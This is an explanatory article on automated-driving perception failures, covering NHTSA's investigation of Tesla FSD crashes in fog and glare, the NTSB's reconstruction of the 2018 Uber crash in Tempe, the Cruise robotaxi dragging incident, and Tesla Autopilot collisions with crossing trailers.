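Tesla's answer was due on 19 January 2026. Electrek reports that the company got two extensions, to 23 February and then to 9 March, after telling NHTSA that it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day.

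NHTSA's documents up to the December request describe the traffic-law case as a preliminary evaluation. Electrek's August article puts it one step short of a recall demand, but the article seems to confuse it with the separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA did upgrade to an engineering analysis. Electrek had distinguished the two cases in March. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the traffic-law case without reporting that the agency had upgraded or closed it. If the case is still a preliminary evaluation, it has been past the agency's eight-month target since June.

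Even if Tesla answers every question, the public may not see the full answers, because the information request lets the company claim confidentiality for business information and file a redacted version for the public record. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem in other federal crash records, where redactions limit what outsiders can learn. The data that would show whether Doty's car registered the signals may therefore be available only to NHTSA and Tesla for years.

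## Fog and glare: the federal investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Part of the light travelling from an object to a camera scatters out of the path, and daylight scatters in from all sides to replace it. A truck therefore looks paler the further away it is, until it matches the grey around it. Its contrast (the difference in brightness between the truck and its background, as a share of the background's brightness) falls exponentially. In even fog by day,

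C(d) = C₀ exp(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β describes how strongly the fog scatters light. Weather services usually report visibility instead, which is roughly the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5 per cent of its original value. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, that distance is about 3/β.

### Detecting a truck in fog without identifying it

A car at 60 mph covers 27 metres during a one-second delay. Braking at 0.7 g takes another 52 metres, so the car needs about 79 metres to stop. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an object 79 metres away keeps about 9 per cent of its contrast.

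In fog, the remaining contrast may be enough to show that something is there but too little to show what it is, because the details that identify an object usually start with less contrast than its outline. Suppose a dark truck's outline has a contrast of 75 per cent against the fog, its wheels and door edges have only 15 per cent, and the network can't use anything below 2 per cent. The network could then detect the outline up to 121 metres away, but the details only up to 67 metres.

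| Visibility | Contrast left at 79 metres | Outline usable up to | Details usable up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 31% | 242 metres | 135 metres |
| 100 metres | 9% | 121 metres | 67 metres |
| 50 metres | 0.9% | 60 metres | 34 metres |

With 200 metres of visibility, the car can identify the truck in time to stop. With 50 metres, it can't detect the truck in time. With 100 metres, it detects the truck early enough but classifies it too late, so the outcome depends on what the planner does about an unidentified object. The 2 per cent cut-off is a guess, but a different one would shift both distances without changing the 54-metre gap between them.

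The formula doesn't account for lit tail lamps, which stay visible from further away than unlit surfaces, or for the car's own headlights, which brighten the fog in front of the camera at night. Even in clear air, a network can detect an object from further away than it can identify it, because a distant object covers few pixels.

NHTSA treats detection distance and classification distance as separate quantities. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, the agency asked for the maximum of each for the car's sensors in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also defined reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside that definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

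Glare, unlike fog, arises inside the camera. Light from a low sun scatters in the lens and adds brightness across the picture, which lowers contrast at every distance. Where the light is strongest, the sensor reaches its maximum reading and records the same value for the road and for a truck standing on it, so later processing cannot recover the difference. This may affect only part of the image, but when the car is driving into a low sun, that part contains the road ahead.

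### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars.

One of the four crashes killed a pedestrian on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. A Model Y running FSD hit her at high speed. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that, according to police, the Tesla also hit a stopped Toyota. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver because the sun had been in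 the driver's eyes. Police date the crash to 27 November, while NHTSA dates it to the 28th. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case has since settled on undisclosed terms.

The police explanation may excuse the driver, but it also shows a weakness in the design. A supervised system relies on the driver to catch what the cameras miss, and both depend on visible light. If the sun also degraded the cameras, it impaired the car and the driver at the same time.

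On 18 March 2026, after 17 months, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one fatal and another with an injury. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. The document identifies the crashes by report number and doesn't mention Camden.

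In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were.

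This evidence about FSD's perception is unusually direct because it comes from a regulator's reading of Tesla's own answers. The system failed at detection and tracking, so these crashes resemble the 50-metre row of the table more than the 100-metre row. A car that could detect the vehicle ahead but not classify it would have had a chance to brake.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The crash rate is also unknown, and NHTSA has not asked for the miles driven in fog or glare.

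The alleged defect has narrowed. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, described it as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it was a failure of the degradation detection system to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla could in principle fix this with better warnings, even if the car still couldn't detect a truck in thick fog.

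### The two "Vision Failsafe" classifiers

Degradation detection is software that checks whether the camera images are still good enough to drive by. Typically a classifier scores the images, and when the score passes a cut-off, the system warns the driver or hands over control.

Detecting poor visibility is hard because the software has to infer from a picture that something is missing from it. A smooth grey patch might be fog hiding a stopped car or an empty road under a grey sky. Dense fog changes the whole image, so it is easier to detect, as it was in the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues.

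Tesla first deployed such a system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the Arizona crash and one day after it reported the death to NHTSA. The timing is probably not a coincidence, because NHTSA refers to updates Tesla made "in response to known subject crashes". When the agency upgraded the case almost two years later, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

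Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. "May have affected" could mean only an earlier alert that didn't change the outcome. Tesla does not appear to claim even a possible effect on the other six crashes, and NHTSA doesn't explain why. In those crashes, the new software might still have missed the glare or fog, or recognised it too late to help.

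In its July letter, NHTSA names two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The Ranker is probably the update begun in 2024, since NHTSA asks whether each crashed car had it installed, but the agency doesn't confirm this. For both, NHTSA asks how many images Tesla used for training and testing, how many of them show fog, glare or airborne dust, and when Tesla expanded the collection. The number for each condition matters because even an enormous collection could contain very few images of dust. NHTSA also requests ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Random selection would make it harder for Tesla to submit only its best images.

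NHTSA also asks for the cut-off and for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because a useless classifier can still score highly. If 1,000 of 100,000 test images show dangerous fog, a classifier that never raises an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time but has 1,000 false negatives.

NHTSA's questions don't show that the training data was thin or the cut-off badly chosen. Its interest in the word "regressions", which Tesla uses in internal documents as a measure of performance, doesn't show a fault either. Software engineers normally use the word for something that worked in an earlier version and stopped working in a later one, but NHTSA has asked Tesla to define it.

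### Less false braking, perhaps at a price

In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed in software released since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, how it made each change, and whether the car then missed more real hazards. The agency mentions tuning a threshold as one method. A threshold high enough to make the car ignore a patch of mist could also make it ignore a faintly visible truck.

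Tesla had a strong reason to reduce false braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly on clear roads, which drivers called phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, among 695,000 cars. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions. Citing a low demonstrated hazard, it closed the case on 29 June 2026, three days before it sent the letter.

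Tesla released two updates aimed at needless braking in February and March 2022. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Some of that decline may come from owners who stopped complaining, since NHTSA found that complaints tended to follow publicity, but needless braking has probably become less common too.

It is unknown whether they also miss more hazards, because the fall in false braking could come from a better network instead of a higher threshold. The counts NHTSA requested from before and after each change could show whether they do.

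### Direct photon counting

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a breakthrough called direct photon counting, which eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the feature, the hardware and software versions that use it, and the results of any tests in poor visibility. It has also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the feature would have improved detection.

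The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. If so, it could help a good deal, because raw readings can preserve faint differences that processing would round away. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness per colour, while a 12-bit sensor records 4,096. But raw readings can't restore detail where the sensor has already reached its maximum, so "eliminates" is a strong word for glare. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, does not extend to fog, where most of the contrast is lost before the light reaches the lens and the rest is hard to distinguish from the sensor's own noise.

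Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had also changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues in the investigation, according to Transport Topics. The article doesn't say what the change involved or how many cars received it.

### Where Tesla's answers stand

Tesla's response was due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The answers on detection distances and the Vision Failsafe classifiers were still due in August.

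That memo, dated 6 August, appears to be the latest official step on the public record, and no version of Tesla's answers has been made public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still describes the case as an engineering analysis and mentions neither a recall nor a closure. A decision would come around September 2027 under the agency's 18-month target.

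Confidentiality may keep these answers from the public too. In December 2024, with its first response, Tesla filed a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently. Tesla argued that competitors could use it to improve their own cars and "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire later response, so no public version exists. For now, the agency's summaries are the main evidence of what Tesla told it.

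### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021. Teslarati reported around that time that Tesla listed its standard safety features as still available on the camera-only cars, although official testers had not yet re-rated functions such as automatic emergency braking on them.

Elon Musk argued for the change by saying that radar can make a car worse. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". This reflects a real engineering problem, because a simple car radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly. A radar accurate only to within 5 degrees has an uncertainty of 7 metres, about two lanes, at a distance of 79 metres. A stationary echo might therefore come from a stopped truck,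 a parked car on the shoulder or a road sign. When the camera shows a clear road and the radar indicates an obstacle, the software has to choose which to rely on, and it will sometimes choose wrongly.

The phantom-braking record contains evidence both for and against removing radar. The complaints that led to that investigation began to climb in November 2021, months after Tesla removed the radar, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the switch to cameras alone. Removing radar therefore did not cure false braking, and may have made it worse at first. Reports from cars that drive by cameras later almost disappeared, which supports the view that software can compensate for the missing radar.

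Musk also conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek replies that such radars now exist everywhere, but this argument applies better to Tesla's current cars than to those of 2021. Electrek's summary that Musk "privately admitted radar-plus-vision is safer" overstates his concession, since he said the opposite about the radar Tesla had.

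The waves from a common car radar pass through fog with little scattering because they are much longer than the droplets are wide. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a radar pulse would probably lose less than a tenth of its power travelling to an object 79 metres away and back.

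Lidar does much worse. Its laser light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, so droplets scatter it roughly as strongly as they scatter visible light, and the pulse has to cross the fog twice. The surviving share is exp(−2βd), or about 0.9 per cent at 79 metres in the same fog. Lidar can still be useful because it can work with very faint echoes, but its range shrinks sharply, and droplets near the car can produce false points. It does better against glare, because it supplies its own light and measures when the pulse returns. Adding lidar to a Tesla would probably help more with low sun than with thick fog.

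These figures are calculations, and real sensors also differ in power, resolution and software. Neither Musk nor Electrek gives any measurements. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe the sensors used in every version from 2020 through 2026 and to provide data on how they perform in fog, smoke and glare. Some cars from that period had radar, so a full answer could provide the measured comparison between radar and cameras that is missing from the public argument.

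In fog, radar improves detection much more than classification. It can detect a vehicle ahead and measure how fast the gap is closing, which is the information a car needs when its camera has lost the vehicle in front. It can't show whether a signal lamp is lit, and it helps little in telling one kind of object from another. Radar is therefore well suited to situations like the further crashes in which FSD lost or never detected a lead vehicle, provided the software doesn't discard echoes from stationary vehicles.

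During NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, Tesla submitted a file titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the supporting tests, the internal messages about the document and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

Electrek says the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, which would help prove the company knew of a defect. NHTSA's description makes this more plausible than the title alone would, but nobody outside Tesla and the agency has published the contents. The title could refer to a single incident or to a proposal that Tesla rejected after testing, or it could be a joke.

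### Why a late warning defeats human supervision

The driver's delay is usually longer than the computer's. Suppose a driver who has been relying on FSD needs 2.5 seconds after an alert to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 60 mph the car covers 67 metres in that time and needs another 52 to stop, or 119 metres altogether. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, even an alert given 100 metres from an obstacle comes too late for a full stop. If the alert comes at 79 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 53 mph. The alert has reduced the impact speed by only about 7 mph, though the system's log will include a warning to the driver.

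A useful warning therefore has to be about the fog itself and come before any particular obstacle matters. NHTSA has asked Tesla to break the sequence into three intervals: from when the fog or glare first appears to when the system recognizes it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD switches off. These delays add up, and the driver reacts only after most of them.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and wants any studies of how the change affects safety. Tesla may have had a decent reason, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds at every patch of mist. But drivers will notice a silent alert only if they are looking at the screen, and someone squinting into low sun may not read it.

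Drivers may also not know that they are responsible for judging whether the weather is suitable for the system. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA said that drivers in the first four crashes may not have realised they had to decide where and when the system was fit to use. In its 2026 letter, the agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. They include Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions", which was posted in reply to a video claiming that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

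The more smoothly a system handles long stretches of routine driving, the less vigilant the driver supervising it becomes, even one who knows the rules. Digital Trends describes this as automation complacency. Tesla counters it with a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. But Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses. A driver facing a low sun is likely to be wearing them, so the monitoring can be off in the same glare that degrades the road cameras.

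Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports two changes to attention monitoring in the version that Tesla began sending to early testers in November 2026. The monitoring now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, which addresses that gap, but it is less strict in the faster driving profiles. Less strict monitoring at higher speeds is hard to reconcile with the stopping distances above.

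The same release notes list improved speed handling in "inclement weather" but don't specify whether that includes fog or how much the car slows. Slowing down would help more than any alert because it doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. In the earlier truck example, a car that needs one second to react can stop within its classification distance at 54 mph when visibility is 100 metres, and at 35 mph when visibility is 50 metres. The software would still have to recognise the fog in time to slow down.

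## The pedestrian in Tempe: detected for seconds, classified again and again

Just before ten on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an Uber operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it started to slow down for her only in the last fifth of a second, if at all.

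Investigators know this because Uber gave them the system's own data. Nobody has published such data for the Camden crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not assign legal blame. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the evidence, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives its conclusions.

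### What the car recorded

The car was travelling at the 45 mph limit in the right of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left, so she had to cross the start of the left-turn lanes and then the left through lane to reach the car's path. The software had four labels for a detected object: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian and "other", meaning unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Assigned class | Predicted path | Planned action |
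|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None | None in response |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary | None in response |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary | None in response |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None in response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left through lane or stationary | Slow down for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary | No change |
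| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppress emergency action for one second |
| 0.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow gradually |

The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph before the impact, mostly because the system had planned a right turn at the next junction. An investigator with only a speed log could easily have mistaken this for a late reaction to Herzberg.

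### A new label, a new object

The system predicted an object's path from the goal it assigned to the object and from the object's tracking history, the list of places where it had already detected the object. The goal depended on the object's label and location, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the prediction software stopped using its tracking history.

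At 5.2 seconds before impact, the lidar software labelled Herzberg "other". It had no earlier positions from which to calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. At 4.2 seconds it changed the label to "vehicle", treated her as a new object, and made the same prediction. After the label had held for 0.3 seconds, the system assigned her a vehicle's goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. For about the next second the label switched back and forth, and the system discarded her tracking history at each switch. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane.

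Between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before the impact, the pedestrian walked about 3 metres, from a point in the turn lanes to the edge of the left through lane, at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that pace she would cross the 4.1-metre-wide lane and reach the car's lane about 2.4 seconds later, or 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the lidar did detect her partly inside it. Extending her past path in a straight line would therefore have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead. The car was then 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the software's limits on braking.

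The lost history only partly explains the failure. The system kept the "bicycle" label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact. In that time Herzberg moved nearly 2 metres sideways and the system had a history of her positions, yet it kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The NTSB lists the discarded history together with the wrong labels and the missing goal, but does not say how much each contributed. Based on the log, the system seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to a bicycle than to the motion it observed. If so, a system that kept every position but relied as heavily on the assumption that bicycles follow lanes might also have hit her.

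### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 116 metres up the road. Elsewhere it could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it detected them continuously and kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it could not predict her crossing this way.

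The NTSB also gives her crossing away from a crosswalk as the reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with the fallback, which would be useless if the software couldn't recognise pedestrians in such places. The missing crosswalk more plausibly explains why the system assigned her no goal, but that leaves open why it classified her as a vehicle and as a bicycle. The bicycle at her side is an obvious possible cause, since a person walking beside a bicycle is a less common sight than either alone. The NTSB doesn't test this in either document.

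They also don't report why Uber left jaywalking out of the design. Uber must have known that pedestrians jaywalk, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Arizona law requires pedestrians to use a crosswalk on some stretches of road and to give way to cars elsewhere, and the median had signs prohibiting crossing. But the median also had brick paving that looked like a path, which the city removed after the crash.

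Traffic rules are a poor basis for predicting what people will do. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg pointed out that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. Uber's system assigned no goal to pedestrians in those places.

### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (the rate of change in acceleration) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

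Uber told investigators that it added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Any braking threshold trades false alarms against late braking, but Uber's rule for what the car did after the delay made late braking more dangerous. The car braked as hard as it was allowed to only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The car therefore didn't brake hard when a crash was certain, even though braking could have made it less severe. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression might be reasonable in experimental software, but concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk to the public.

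When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and doing 43 mph. Even if it had braked at once, the limit on jerk meant it would have needed more than a second to reach full permitted braking. A simple calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes gives an impact speed of a little over 30 mph instead of 39. With the looser jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed falls to the low twenties, and the energy to about a third of that in the actual crash. The car would probably still have hit her without suppression, but suppression and the jerk limit together removed a real chance that the crash would be survivable.

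The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car missed her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

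### How the Board divided the faults

The NTSB faulted Uber for failing to manage a weakness in perception that the company should have expected. It did not treat the wrong labels as unacceptable in themselves, because identifying objects is difficult for any automated system. The same finding covers prediction, where the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking and discarded an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. In planning, the faults were that the software was designed not to brake when a crash was unavoidable, and that Uber switched off Volvo's systems without fully replacing their functions.

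The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards.

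The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to respond. Herzberg appears in the dashcam video only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much easier to see there than the video suggests. A police officer driving the same car could make out a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. The test was easier than the real situation because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but it shows that a recording can badly misrepresent what a person could have seen.

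The NTSB found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to this distraction. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew in each car from two operators to one to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors in the crash.

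This ranking makes sense for a test programme, where everyone expects the software to fail and safety depends on the people and systems around it. It is less useful for judging the software, because an alert operator would have prevented the crash without correcting any of the faults in the log. The legal outcome is little help either. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's family within weeks. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024).

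### What Uber changed, and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber had put a second operator back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

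At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber said this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

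The result is plausible, since 88 metres is about twice the distance the car needed to stop. But it is Uber's own account of a single scene that its engineers already knew in detail, and the new version contained other changes, so the test can't establish which changes made the difference. It is an especially weak test of the repair to the tracking history, because if the new software classified Herzberg correctly from 4.5 seconds onwards, it hardly needed to keep her history when her label changed. A harder test would have forced the label to keep switching and checked whether the car still predicted her path.

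Uber also reported that removing suppression had not increased false alarms. That evidence comes from driving at up to 25 mph, where a car has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake hard, so it does not show how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph. Another developer has since acquired the division, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

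### What later designs removed, and what could recur

Uber repaired its tracking history, but other trackers can still fail when an object's label changes. *QDTrack* (2022) presents a research program for tracking objects in video and reports that it can fail when a label switches, because it links two detections only if they share a category. *CORT* (2024), which analyzes tracking on small on-board computers, describes a similar effect from a single wrong label. If the detector calls a car a bus in one image, the tracker starts a new track for the bus and continues the car's old track using only predicted positions.

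Other researchers have separated tracking from classification. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) proposes linking every object between neighbouring images regardless of its label. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) does the same, then gives each object its most frequent past label. In Tempe, that method could have preserved Herzberg's tracking history, but the most frequent label would have been "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", because the software never produced the right one. The planner would still have needed to give her sideways movement more weight than the label. Carmakers rarely publish their tracking software, so outsiders can't tell which approach a given car uses.

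Any system that waits for several more images before it brakes hard could bring back a milder form of action suppression. The wait does the most harm when the system has already recognised the hazard late.

A system can also lose a person's tracking history without any change of label. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what followed. The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute, but it dropped her track 2 seconds before hitting her and classified her only intermittently after that. Braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would have prevented contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second after she entered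 the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The robotaxi braked only because its software had detected that something was occupying the road ahead. It braked too late, and that detection left no record that a person was involved. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the woman about 6 metres. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, and the system briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

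Almost 5 seconds before the Cruise robotaxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical". After Tempe, Uber added a new goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, but that change would not have covered a collision between a pedestrian and another car.

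## The side of a truck: from Williston in 2016 to parked patrol cars in 2026

Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg repeatedly but did not correctly predict her path. In two fatal Tesla crashes in Florida, the cars registered little or nothing of a truck's trailer blocking the road. Both cars were using Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla system than FSD. Autopilot combines lane-keeping with cruise control that slows for the vehicle ahead.

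### Two cars that drove under trailers

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck near Williston turned left across a divided highway. A Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of its trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated, and the driver didn't brake.

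Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 in Delray Beach drove under a trailer in much the same way. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how the truck pulled out of a farm driveway before dawn and crossed the road at about 11 mph. The car was doing 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and again neither the car nor its driver braked.

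In the Delray Beach crash, a system that reacted only to objects in its own lane would have had very little time to respond, even though the truck was crossing slowly. The car hit the trailer about 13 metres behind the truck's front bumper. If the truck's speed was steady, its front end reached the car's path only 2.6 seconds before the impact. The car covered 80 metres in that time, almost exactly the distance it needed to stop under firm braking. If the system had taken one second to confirm the hazard before braking, the car would still have hit the trailer at about 42 mph. To do better, the software would have had to predict the crossing while the truck was still on the driveway.

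The NTSB blamed both crashes on the truck drivers' failure to give way and the car drivers' inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting drivers disengage from driving.

### What the camera had learned to recognise

Autopilot's camera in the Williston car used an EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the agency's investigation of the crash, explains that the chip classified vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends. A footnote adds that the side of a trailer would not count as a "true" target in that data.

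That choice of images made sense for a product designed to prevent rear-end collisions. From behind, a vehicle is an upright shape narrower than its lane, usually with a lamp on each side and wheels that meet the road. A trailer crossing the road is a long horizontal band that extends beyond the lane on both sides. The lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 1.1 metres above the ground, so open road was visible beneath it. A person recognizes both views as a truck, but for a network that learned to identify vehicles from rear views, the side view may differ from its training images as much as a new kind of object would.

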